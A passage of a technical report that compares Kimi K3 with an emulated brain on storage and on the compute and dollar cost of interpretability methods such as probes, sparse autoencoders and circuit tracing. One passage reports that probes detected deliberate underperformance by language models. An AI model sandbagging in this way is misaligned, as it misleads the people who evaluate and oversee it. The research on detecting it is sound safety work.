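A synapse's strength resembles a parameter in that both determine how strongly one part of a network affects another, and learning adjusts both. They also need similar storage. The measurements from rat hippocampus suggest about 4.7 bits for a synapse's strength, and most of K3's parameters take 4.25 bits, including their share of the scaling factor. At 4.7 bits each, the strengths in a brain would take 100 terabytes, about 60 times as much as K3's weights (own arithmetic). The similarity in bits is probably a coincidence, since Moonshot chose a format that current chips handle well and trained the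 model to tolerate it.

A synapse is more complex than a parameter. A parameter is a single number, but a fairly full snapshot stores seven numbers for each synapse, not counting the address of the receiving neuron. A synapse's effect also varies with recent spikes and activity elsewhere on the same dendrite, whereas a parameter always multiplies its input by the same amount.

Other differences point the opposite way. A pair of neurons can share many synapses, whereas each pair of input and output in a language model's tables has one parameter. Counting connected pairs of neurons instead of synapses could make the brain's total several times smaller. K3 also reuses its parameters, applying the same tables to every token in a text, wherever the token appears. A brain can't reuse its synapses this way, so it needs separate ones to detect the same kind of edge on the left and right sides of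 the visual field. An unknown number of the brain's 170 trillion synapses must therefore be near-duplicates that a language model could replace with one set of parameters.

The comparison changes again if we count how often each system uses its connections. At one spike per neuron per second, spikes in the brain reach 170 trillion synapses every second. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each of 62 tokens, or 6.4 trillion parameter uses a second, so the brain is ahead by a factor of 26 instead of 61. Ergo in its fastest mode reaches 121 trillion, about 70% of the brain's rate. If neurons fire once every ten seconds on average, Ergo is ahead by a factor of seven (all own arithmetic).

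Even among language models, parameter counts are a poor guide to ability. Stanciuc reproduces a chart from Mistral in which Large 4 scores 41 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, while K3, with almost three times as many parameters, scores 21 per cent. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as K3 but scores 65.7 per cent, according to Metro Libre. Moonshot ran that test itself, so the setup may explain part of the gain, but a threefold difference between models of equal size suggests that training matters a great deal.

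The synapse-to-parameter ratio is useful for estimating memory once we have figures for the bytes needed per synapse and per parameter. It doesn't measure how much more a brain can do than a model, or how much harder a brain would be to understand.

### Copies of a model and copies of a brain

Every copy of K3 has the same fixed weights. If a thousand servers run it, operators can save the state of every copy by storing one 1.6-terabyte file and the text of each conversation. Anything researchers learn about a parameter on one server is also true on the others, and stays true as long as nobody retrains the model.

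Copies of an emulated brain would start out identical, but their synapses would begin to change in different ways as soon as they received different inputs. The copies would still share much of their wiring, which operators could store once, but each would need its own values for synaptic strengths and the variables involved in changing them. At 5 bytes per synapse, these values would take up 850 terabytes per copy, or 0.85 exabytes for a thousand copies (own arithmetic). Each copy would also gain and lose synapses, which would add to this total. A map of one copy's synaptic strengths would also go out of date, for the other copies and for the same copy after it had learned something.

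The tables in K3's 69 fixed-memory layers are somewhat like changing synapses. They link keys to values, and the model updates them with every token it reads, so a later query can retrieve what an earlier token contributed. But the tables together have only 109 million entries, less than a millionth of the number of synapses in a brain (own arithmetic), and each conversation starts with new ones.

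### One instance or a whole deployment

The ratio of 390 between the spike list and K3's activations is for a single conversation. A deployed model handles many conversations at once, often with the same copy of the weights, because it is more efficient to fetch the weights from memory once for a whole group of tokens. About 390 simultaneous conversations, each at 62 tokens a second, would produce as much activation data as one brain's spike list (own arithmetic).

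Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's models process nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for other companies' software. That is 46 trillion tokens a day, not counting Google's own products, such as the Gemini app. Google doesn't publish the dimensions of its models, but if each token produced as many activations as in K3, the total would be about 950 exabytes a day, roughly 22,000 times the 44 petabytes in one brain's spike list for a day (own arithmetic). Storing all of it would fill the world's estimated digital storage in 17 days.

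This estimate is probably too high. The Decoder quotes Pichai on the heavy demand for Gemini Flash, Google's cheaper line of models, which may well have smaller layers than K3. Some tokens may also be repeated input, for which the servers reuse a saved cache and skip most of the calculation. Moonshot charges a tenth of the normal price for such tokens, according to SemiAnalysis. Even if the average model produced a tenth of K3's activations per token, and nine in ten tokens came from a cache and required no calculation, the deployment would still produce about 220 times as much data as the spike list (own arithmetic).

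The deployment's activations, originally estimated at 950 exabytes, are 64 times as large as a brain record of one voltage per neuron 1,000 times a second. A record of every electrophysiological variable is about 9,000 times as large as the deployment's activations (own arithmetic). One brain therefore produces more data than one conversation on any of these measures, but less than a large deployment unless the record includes the insides of its neurons.

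A researcher trying to explain a particular answer can usually study only the conversation that produced it, because activations in one user's conversation don't affect those in another's. The spikes in a brain can't be divided up this way, because each neuron gets input from thousands of others. A recording of one neuron in every 390 would omit most of what caused the recorded neurons' activity.

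## What it costs to analyse language models now

Copying a language model's activations is easy because the software has already computed them. Working out what they mean, which researchers call interpretability, takes more effort. Linear probing, the method that uses the least computation, can take less than an hour on one chip. Circuit tracing, the most ambitious method, may require an extra network many times larger than the model being studied.

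An H100, a common Nvidia GPU, does about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP an hour at half its peak speed. The dollar costs below assume a rental price of 3 dollars an hour per GPU.

### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a model's activations contain one particular piece of information, such as whether a statement is false. Researchers run the model on true and false statements and save the activations from one layer, which are a list of numbers for each statement. They fit a formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results with a constant, so that the total is high for false statements and low for true ones. In Kimi K3, the list from one layer has 7,168 numbers, so a probe has 7,169 parameters, including the constant.

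Nearly all of the compute goes into running the model. Running K3 on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 10^18 FLOP, or 35 minutes on one H100. Once trained, the probe adds about 14,000 FLOP per token to K3's 208 billion (own arithmetic), so an operator could leave it running on every conversation.

A probe can only test for a property that somebody has already chosen and collected examples of. A probe trained to detect false statements may instead detect an unusual topic that the false examples happened to share. Even a probe that does detect falsehood can't show that the model uses that information when it answers.

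### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers can test whether a part matters by changing it and running the model again. In ablation, they replace the part's output with zero or its average value. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and copy one activation from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the copied activation carried information about the country.

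Testing each part takes about one run, so the total compute is roughly 2 FLOP × active parameters × tokens in the prompt × parts tested. K3 has 8,928 attention heads, and testing each of them on a 100-token prompt takes 1.9 × 10^17 FLOP, or about six minutes on an H100. But when two heads do the same job, switching off only one may change nothing, so finding these cases requires testing heads in pairs. Testing all 40 million pairs would take about 460 hours (own arithmetic), and testing every group of three would be infeasible.

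Attribution patching avoids most of these runs. It estimates the effect of every patch from a few passes through the model, using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each activation changed very slightly. The estimates can be wrong when a patch makes a large change. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Miller and colleagues, who found that common measures of a circuit's accuracy depend heavily on seemingly minor details of the ablation.

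### Sparse autoencoders

Before patching a model, researchers have to decide what counts as a part. A single number in a layer is often a poor choice, because it may respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have numbers, so each concept is spread over many numbers and each number contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it with two equations:

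f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is a list of n activations and f is a much longer list of M feature strengths. The function σ sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero. The second equation computes x̂, an approximation of the original activations, from the few features that remain. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂, plus a penalty for each active feature. If training works well, many features have a recognisable meaning, such as fraudulent emails.

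The two tables, W_enc and W_dec, each contain n × M numbers, so an autoencoder has about 2nM parameters. Google's Gemma 2 9B, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, has a width of 3,584. An autoencoder with 131,072 features for one of its layers has about 940 million parameters. One with about a million features has 7.5 billion, almost as many as the whole model (own arithmetic).

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 12 × n × M × tokens in total. The activations used as training data take up:

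bytes = tokens × recording sites × width × bytes per number

A recording site is one place in one layer where researchers save activations. The amount of saved data doesn't depend on the number of features in the dictionary, so a larger dictionary takes more computing but no more disk space, unless it also needs more tokens.

### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, was an early attempt to cover whole models. Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders on every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and on three layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. In the two smaller models they recorded three sites per layer: the attention output, the feed-forward output and the list passed to the next layer. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. Each autoencoder trained on 4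 to 16 billion tokens. The team saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations and used more than 20 per cent as much computing as it took to train GPT-3.

The storage formula comes close to the published figures. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and therefore 126 recording sites. With 8 billion tokens, a width of 3,584 and 4 bytes per number, it needs 14.5 petabytes. The smaller model, with 78 sites and a width of 2,304, adds 5.8 petabytes, for a total of 20.2 petabytes, or 17.9 pebibytes (own arithmetic). Lieberum and colleagues give 17 pebibytes for these two models. The rest of the 20 pebibytes came from the 27-billion-parameter model, the autoencoders trained on 16 billion tokens, and spare data. The original text would fit in about 18 gigabytes at 18 bits per token (own arithmetic), roughly a millionth of the space.

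The computing formula also works, but only if we count every version. For each site and dictionary size, the team trained several autoencoders with different numbers of active features, for a total of more than 2,000. Training one version of each would take about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Five versions of each would take 6 × 10^22, about a fifth of GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 (own arithmetic).

At 3 dollars an hour, that computing would cost around 100,000 dollars. Storing 22.5 petabytes for a single month at 20 dollars per terabyte would cost 450,000 dollars (own arithmetic). At these cloud prices, keeping the activations from one site of the 9B model for ten days would cost about 770 dollars, while running the model again over the same 8 billion tokens would cost about 250 (own arithmetic). Lieberum and colleagues nevertheless found that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper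 than running the model again. Google's own disks are presumably much cheaper than cloud storage, and the team also valued being able to retrain autoencoders. Training a single autoencoder on the 9B model without delays meant reading more than a gigabyte a second from disk.

The second collection covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), gives totals of about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than 1 trillion trained parameters. The five models have 44 billion parameters in total, or 89 billion counting their chat versions separately, so the tools have at least 11 times as many parameters as the models they describe (own arithmetic).

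If the team saved four sites per layer at 4 bytes per number, the storage formula implies that 110 petabytes would hold the activations from roughly 11 billion tokens (own arithmetic), which is within the range used for the first collection. The fourth site is the input to each layer's feed-forward part, which is needed to train transcoders, the collection's other main tool.

### Why tools that span layers grow so fast

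An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, while a transcoder predicts the output of a layer's feed-forward part from that part's input, so a transcoder's features can replace a step of the model's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Models often repeat nearly the same step in several layers, and one cross-layer feature can replace all of those repeated steps.

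The disadvantage is size, because in a model with L layers, a feature in the first layer needs L output lists, one in the second needs L − 1, and so on. If every layer has the same number of features, there are L(L + 1)/2 output tables in total. A model with 26 layers needs 351 tables, compared with 26 for separate transcoders. One with 62 layers, such as the largest Gemma 3, needs 1,953 (own arithmetic). Doubling the number of layers therefore roughly quadruples the number of parameters, and also the amount of computation if the software multiplies by every entry.

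Most of those multiplications are by zero, because at most a few hundred features are active for any token. In the technical paper *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used software that skips the inactive features. Most of the remaining work is deciding which features are active, and it grows in proportion to the number of layers. The number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers, so the team split the parameters across many chips. To shorten training, they also started from single-layer tools that were already trained. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. The multi-layer tools for the three larger models span only four layers.

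Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much computing Gemma 2 would need without this shortcut. A cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter model would take 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP, or 210 H100 hours. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter model would take 6.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or 3,844 H100 hours. The second transcoder would have about 400 billion parameters, more than 40 times as many as the model itself (own arithmetic).

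### Tracing a circuit

Ameisen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder to trace how a model arrived at a particular token.

1. They run the model on a prompt and record which features are active at each token.
2. They substitute the features for the feed-forward parts, and add a correction wherever the features fail to match the real activations. These corrections appear in the final graph as "error nodes", which have no explanation.
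3. They hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the effect of one feature on another becomes a simple weighted sum.
4. For each active feature, they run a backward pass through the model to calculate how much every earlier feature contributed to it.
5. They remove the least influential features and connections, group similar features by hand, and interpret what remains.
6. They test the interpretation by suppressing features in the real model and checking that the output changes as the graph predicts.

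In one example, the model completes a sentence saying which sport Michael Jordan plays. The graph shows one path from "plays" and "sport" to features that favour the names of sports, and another from Jordan's name to features about basketball. Suppressing either path greatly affected the answer but had less effect on the other path, as expected from the graph.

The transcoder only has to be trained once for each model. After that, the compute needed depends on the prompt. Step 4 needs one backward pass per active feature, and longer prompts have both more active features and slower passes, so the compute grows with about the square of the prompt's length. Ameisen and colleagues found 235 active features per token in their largest transcoder. At that rate, a 100-token prompt on a model like K3 would take a quarter of an hour on an H100, and a 10,000-token conversation would take about 2,700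 hours (own arithmetic). Ameisen and colleagues limit the number of passes by tracing only from the most influential features.

The table gives rough costs for applying the four methods to K3. Nobody has published such a cross-layer transcoder for it.

| Work on Kimi K3 | What the cost grows with | FLOP | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, 10,000 examples | tokens | 1.0 × 10^18 | 0.6 |
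| Ablating every attention head on a 100-token prompt | parts × prompt length | 1.9 × 10^17 | 0.1 |
| Running K3 on 16 billion tokens to collect activations | tokens | 3.3 × 10^21 | 1,800 |
| Training one autoencoder with a million features | width × features × tokens | 1.4 × 10^21 | 800 |
| Training a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features | width × features × layers × tokens | 9.9 × 10^23 | 550,000 |
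| Tracing one 100-token prompt | active features × prompt length | 4.9 × 10^17 | 0.3 |

We calculated all the figures ourselves, assuming 16 billion training tokens for the autoencoder and the transcoder, and that inactive features are not skipped. The transcoder would have about 10 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as K3, and would cost around $1.7 million to train.

### Work on the largest models

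Laboratories began applying these methods to their leading models several years ago. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025), from OpenAI, describes an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. The computation it required can't be calculated from these figures because Anthropic doesn't publish Haiku's width or number of layers.

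The largest public examples from outside the laboratories that build the models come from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In 2025, its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* introduced two autoencoders for DeepSeek R1 (671 billion parameters) and called them the first public ones for a model of that size. In February 2026, its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* described an autoencoder for Kimi K2 Thinking (a trillion parameters).

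The K2 work used the activations of a single layer over 3 billion tokens. With K2's width of 7,168 and 2 bytes per number, that is 43 terabytes (own arithmetic), which Goodfire compressed to about 33. The hard part was extracting the activations quickly, because software that serves large models combines text from different users into batches, breaks up long prompts and splits the calculation across GPUs. Goodfire modified this kind of software to copy activations to disk in the background and track which token each belonged to. A node with 8 GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second, so ten nodes could finish in six hours. At 3 dollars per GPU-hour, that is about 1,400 dollars (own arithmetic), not including the training of the autoencoder or the engineers' time. Goodfire could then change K2's reasoning by strengthening chosen features as the model ran. The company doesn't report how accurately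 the autoencoder reconstructs K2's activations.

Analysing one layer leaves most of the model uncovered, but the cost of covering the rest would grow more slowly than parameter counts suggest. K3 has about 300 times as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B, but its layers pass on only 4.4 times as many numbers per token. Recording three sites in each of K3's 93 layers for 16 billion tokens, at 2 bytes per number, would produce about 79 petabytes, less than Gemma Scope 2 used. Training a million-feature autoencoder for every site would cost around 830,000 dollars (own arithmetic). Goodfire points out that larger models encode more concepts and finer distinctions, so a million features per site may be too few, and training ten times as many would cost around 8.3 million dollars.

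A large AI company could easily afford this, but most university groups could not. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, still describe training as expensive and the supply of open autoencoders as limited. Their collection, from the Chinese company Alibaba, covers models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

### Labelling features by machine

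An autoencoder produces features that are numbered but not named, so McDougall and colleagues use a language model to name them. They show the model passages where a feature is active and others where it is inactive, and ask it to explain the feature. They then give a model the explanation and a shuffled set of passages, and ask which ones activate the feature. The explanation scores well if the model sorts the passages correctly.

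The cost of labelling features depends on how many there are and on the price of the model that labels them. If writing and testing one label takes 6,000 tokens at a dollar per million, labelling the 30 million features in Gemma Scope would cost 180,000 dollars, more than renting the chips to train the autoencoders. Labelling K3, with a million features at each site, would cost about 1.8 million dollars. A person who spent five minutes on each Gemma Scope feature would need about 1,250 working years (all own arithmetic). Researchers can avoid most of this work by labelling only the features that appear in the cases they study.

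Machine labels are also less reliable. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from them but generally trusted labels written by people. People make mistakes too, even in arithmetic, where researchers can check a feature against every possible sum. The team concluded from examples in ordinary text that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect the problem to be worse for subjects such as refusals, where the differences between features are harder to define.

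### How much of the behaviour the results explain

The most direct test of an explanation is to run the model with the features in place of the original parts. Ameisen and colleagues did this with an 18-layer research model and a transcoder with 10 million features. The altered model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80 per cent. This excluded the easiest cases, so the match would probably be better on typical text.

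The average reconstruction error, which measures how much the outputs reconstructed from the features differ from the originals, was about 11.5 per cent for this model. For Haiku it was 21.7 per cent, even though Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features. In a representative graph for the smaller model, 61 per cent of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figure was 37 per cent. People then simplify the graph to make it readable, which removes more of the explanation.

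Anthropic's researchers judged that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Haiku. The estimate is subjective and depends on which prompts they chose, but no better measure of the work's overall success is available. Even the successful analyses explained only part of what the model did.

Some failures are easy to understand. When the team asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The model did that by directing attention to the right option, and the method treats attention patterns as given. In another case, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Nearly everything in the graph for those letters was an error node, so the team couldn't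 trace the cause of the refusal.

Features can also be too specific. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Features in larger transcoders tended to be more specialised.

### Whether the limit is money or method

Expense limits who can analyse language models and how many layers they can cover. It explains why the large Gemma 3 models have no full cross-layer transcoders, and perhaps why Goodfire recorded a single layer of K2. But incomplete explanation is a more serious problem than expense, because it remains even when a laboratory has the money. Anthropic could pay for 30 million features and still explained only a minority of Haiku's answers to its satisfaction.

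More spending would help to some extent. Larger dictionaries reduced the reconstruction error in both of Anthropic's models, and Haiku's higher error may mean that it needs more features. But the returns diminished as the dictionaries grew, and adding feed-forward features will not explain attention patterns, because the method holds them fixed. Ameisen and colleagues also changed a feature and compared the effects in the real model and its substitute. The effects agreed fairly well one layer later but diverged over further layers, and they diverged slightly more with larger dictionaries.

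A low reconstruction error may not mean the explanation is right. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests the method on a small artificial network whose true circuit is known. The network computes its answer in several steps, but the transcoder can replace them with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same output. The penalty for active features encourages this, because the shortcuts need fewer of them. Evidence that this also happens in real language models is preliminary. If it is common, a more accurate transcoder could make researchers more confident in a wrong explanation.

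The results also have to be short enough for someone to read. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other details irrelevant to safety. Its researchers had compared pairs of prompts to try to isolate the relevant features in Claude Opus 4.6, but still found the work "unwieldy". They have since tried averaging the activations over a whole conversation turn before applying the autoencoder. For a 500-token answer, this produces one list of features instead of 500 (own arithmetic), but it no longer shows at which token each feature was active.

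Probes avoid the expense and most of the reading, since each returns a single score. In experiments on Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models, probes detected deliberate underperformance with 90 to 96 per cent accuracy before the models had written anything. The probes showed which layer had the strongest signal, but not the steps that led from an instruction to underperform to a particular wrong answer.

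## What the same methods would cost on an emulated brain

Nobody has applied these methods to a human-scale emulation, so every cost given here for an emulated brain is this report's own calculation. The estimates assume 86 billion neurons that fire once a second on average, and 10^18 FLOP for each simulated second, Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a spiking model. They also use the same H100 rental price as before. That price is probably optimistic for running an emulation, because it assumes the chips reach half their peak speed. CerebroSim reached 1.1 per cent of its nodes' peak, so the running costs could be about 45 times higher.

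### Autoencoders for 86 billion neurons

An autoencoder for the brain could take a simple input: the number of spikes each neuron fired in the last tenth of a second, a list of 86 billion numbers. If the dictionary has eight features for each neuron, the parameter count, 2nM, becomes 16n², or about 1.2 × 10^23. At two bytes each, the parameters would fill 240 zettabytes, about 15 times the world's estimated digital storage in 2025.

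The total is so large because every feature needs two weights for every neuron. A feature for one layer of Kimi K3 has 14,336 weights, and a feature for the whole brain would have 172 billion. Training the autoencoder on 4 to 16 billion samples, the range used for Gemma Scope, would take between 2.8 × 10^33 and 1.1 × 10^34 FLOP. That is at least 5 million times the largest published training estimate listed by Epoch AI, a research organisation, in September 2025 (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP). Developers have probably exceeded that estimate since.

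Even 16 billion samples would be far too few. The dictionary would have 43 features for every sample, so it could memorise the samples without finding any recurring patterns. Gemma Scope's autoencoders with 131,072 features had roughly 61,000 training tokens per feature, assuming they were trained on 8 billion tokens. Matching that ratio for the brain would require 4.2 × 10^16 samples. At ten samples a second, one emulated brain would take 130 million years to produce them.

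Dividing the brain into patches makes the problem manageable. With 100,000 neurons per patch, there are 860,000 patches, and each needs an autoencoder with 160 billion parameters. The total is 1.4 × 10^17 parameters, or 275 petabytes, which would fit in a large data centre. For patches of s neurons, the total is 16 × 86 billion × s, so halving the patch size halves the total. Training on 4 billion samples would cost about 6,400 dollars per patch, or 5.5 billion dollars for the whole brain. Training on 16 billion samples would raise the total to 22 billion dollars. Labelling all 688 billion features would add 4 billion dollars at the price assumed earlier for language models, and probably more, because the labelling model would have to process sights, sounds and movements as well as text.

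At the density of the human cortex sample, 100,000 neurons occupy about 6 cubic millimetres. A pattern that links vision to speech would therefore span many patches and appear as separate features in their dictionaries, with nothing to show that the features belong together. Researchers could train a second set of autoencoders on the features from the first, but this would recover only the patterns that the first set kept. If a pattern changes the activity in each patch only slightly, every autoencoder may discard its part as noise, even though the change would be obvious across all 860,000 patches.

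Each feature could instead read from 10,000 neurons anywhere in the brain. This would take 1.4 × 10^16 parameters, a tenth as many as the patches need. But someone would have to choose those neurons before knowing which ones work together. The wiring diagram would help, since neurons that share many targets are reasonable candidates.

Tracing circuits brings the parameter count back up to 5.9 × 10^22, half that of the undivided autoencoder, if each transcoder feature reads from one patch and can write to every neuron. In a language model, cross-layer transcoders save some parameters because the layers run in order, so a feature never has to write to an earlier layer. That saving doesn't carry over to a brain, where regions connect in loops and any patch might affect any other.

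Storage is a smaller problem than training. The 110 petabytes that Google stored for Gemma Scope 2 would hold about two and a half days of one brain's spike list. The spike list would fill 200 exabytes for 4 billion samples and 800 exabytes for 16 billion. Researchers could avoid storing any of it by training the autoencoders while the emulation runs.

### Decades of emulated experience

At an assumed rate of ten samples a second, collecting 4 to 16 billion samples takes 13 to 51 years of emulated experience. Sampling more often would add little information, because each sample would resemble the one before. If the activity changes so slowly that only one sample a second is useful, the range becomes 127 to 507 years.

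Running a thousand copies in parallel at normal speed could cut the time needed to collect the samples to 5 to 19 days, and running one copy at 100 times normal speed would cut it to between 46 days and six months. Both approaches need the same total computation, between 4 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, because every simulated second still has to be calculated. That would cost 0.7 to 2.7 billion dollars. Running K3 on 16 billion tokens takes about a 500,000th of the upper FLOP figure. A thousand copies also need a thousand times as many chips at once as one copy at normal speed, and separate memory for each copy's changing synapses.

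The copies would need different experiences, or they would produce nearly the same samples. Short parallel runs have the advantage that synapses have less time to change than in one long run. A feature that an autoencoder finds in the first year of a 51-year run may no longer exist in the last. But running a thousand copies for 19 days each would not show how the brain responds to something that takes years to learn.

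### Silencing neurons one at a time

To ablate a neuron, a researcher would restore a snapshot, keep the neuron silent while running the emulation for one simulated second, and compare the result with an untouched run. Repeating this for every neuron takes 86 billion runs of 10^18 FLOP each, or 8.6 × 10^28 FLOP. This is about 170 times Epoch's largest training-compute estimate from September 2025. Renting the chips would cost about 140 billion dollars, and the supercomputer that ran CerebroSim would need 110,000 years at the speed it sustained.

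The cost depends heavily on how detailed the emulation is. The first row of the table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, and the other rows multiply those estimates by the length and number of runs.

| FLOP needed | Neuron populations | Spiking neurons | Electrophysiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulated second | 10^15 | 10^18 | 10^22 |
| 10,000 five-second examples for a probe | 5 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^26 |
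| 4 billion samples at ten a second | 4 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^30 |
| Silencing each population or neuron for one second | 10^23 | 8.6 × 10^28 | 8.6 × 10^32 |

The population model has only 100 million parts, and silencing each one to test it would cost about 170,000 dollars. A single autoencoder with 1.6 × 10^17 parameters, about as many as all the patches of the spiking model together, could cover the whole model. But a population model represents only averages, so it can't show what any one neuron does. At the electrophysiological level, running the examples for one probe takes as much computing as Epoch's largest training estimate, and silencing every neuron takes 1.7 million times as much.

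One run per neuron may not be enough. In a chaotic emulation, silencing almost any neuron would soon change the spikes everywhere, so a difference between two runs is weak evidence that the neuron mattered. Researchers would have to repeat each test with different random numbers and compare the averages, and a hundred repeats would take a hundred times as much computation. Silencing neurons in pairs, to find those that can stand in for each other, would take 3.7 × 10^39 FLOP even with one run per pair.

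Recomputing only the affected neurons would help for only a few steps. If each neuron has 2,000 partners that don't overlap, a change can reach 8 billion neurons in three steps and the whole brain in four. Attribution patching would help far more, but it needs gradients, which spiking models don't readily provide because a spike either happens or doesn't. However, Zanichelli and colleagues describe newer simulators that can calculate approximate gradients to fit a model to data.

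A staged search is more practical. Silencing each of 100,000 regions for a second takes 10^23 FLOP. Researchers could then test every neuron in the ten most influential regions for 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $14 million, a ten-thousandth of the cost of testing the whole brain. The staged search would miss important neurons in a region where two groups have opposite effects, because silencing them together might change very little.

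### How many dimensions neural activity has

Whether anyone needs to record or test every neuron depends on how independently the neurons act. If the activity of all 86 billion followed a few hundred shared patterns, recording a few thousand neurons might reveal every pattern.

Researchers study this by treating each moment of activity as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Each direction is called a component, and the amount of variation along it is its variance, λ. A common way to count the dimensions is the participation ratio:

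D = (λ1 + λ2 + …)² / (λ1² + λ2² + …)

The participation ratio is 10 for ten components with equal variance and close to 1 if one component has nearly all the variance. Wang, Mai and colleagues point out in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* that quite different patterns of variance can have the same ratio. Variances of 7, 7 and 1 give 2.27, as do variances of 9, 3 and 3.

Early recordings suggested that neural activity has very few dimensions. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, collected results from 20 publications on insects and mammals. In the largest recording, 12 dimensions captured much of the variance among 993 recorded units. But in such experiments, the animals usually repeated a simple task many times, and the researchers averaged the repetitions. Averaging removes activity that differs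 between repetitions, including activity unrelated to the task.

Later work with more varied stimuli found many more dimensions. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded large populations of neurons in awake mice viewing natural images. The variance of the nth component was proportional to 1/n. This pattern persisted after the researchers removed the corresponding pattern from the images, so it didn't simply come from them. If 10,000 components follow this rule, the first ten contain 30 per cent of the variance and the first hundred 53 per cent, but reaching 90 per cent takes about 3,800 (own arithmetic).

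Researchers disagree about the exact rule. Pospisil and Pillow (2025), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, developed statistical tools for recordings with more neurons than trials, where noise can distort the smaller components. They found that the later components shrink faster than 1/n, so the mouse's visual responses have substantially fewer dimensions than Stringer and colleagues concluded. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* supports the opposite view for people, reporting that responses to natural scenes follow a power law across nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions and that different people share these dimensions.

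*Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* (Manley, Demas and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest recording, which covered up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex. Sixteen dimensions related to the animal's behaviour contained half of the variance, but the number of dimensions kept growing as the researchers included more neurons, with no sign of a limit. The additional dimensions had no immediate connection to behaviour, and their fine-grained patterns extended across the cortex. The data are available to other researchers (Medical Xpress, 2024), who can therefore check whether the growth depends on the method of analysis.

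### Why the counts disagree

*Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* (Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dimensions do reach a limit. The researchers used electrodes to record 125 to 520 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice that were free to run on a treadmill in front of a blank screen. They estimated how the participation ratio would grow in a larger sample of N neurons with this formula:

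D = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²))

Here v measures how much the neurons differ in their own variances, m is the average covariance (the extent to which two neurons vary together), and s is the spread of the covariances across pairs, all relative to the average variance. D grows almost in proportion to N when N is small and levels off at 1/(m² + s²) when N is large. For example, if m is zero and s is 0.1, the limit is 100 (own arithmetic). In the mouse recordings, D had levelled off by the time N reached a few thousand.

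The team tested the method on images of about 10,000 neurons in the frontal cortex. Estimates from random samples of 275 neurons agreed well with direct measurements from the larger group. *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* (Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera, 2016) found that the number of dimensions grew in proportion to the number of neurons. The formula explains this result, since the study recorded small groups of neurons in rats, for which the formula predicts nearly proportional growth.

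The limit that Dahmen and colleagues found applies to a local circuit. Extending it to a whole brain would mean assuming that distant neurons covary as much as nearby ones. Wang and colleagues found a limit across the whole brain of young zebrafish, but they tracked only about 2,000 spots per fish, and each spot probably combined several neurons. Such coarse recording could have hidden fine-grained patterns like those in the mouse cortex.

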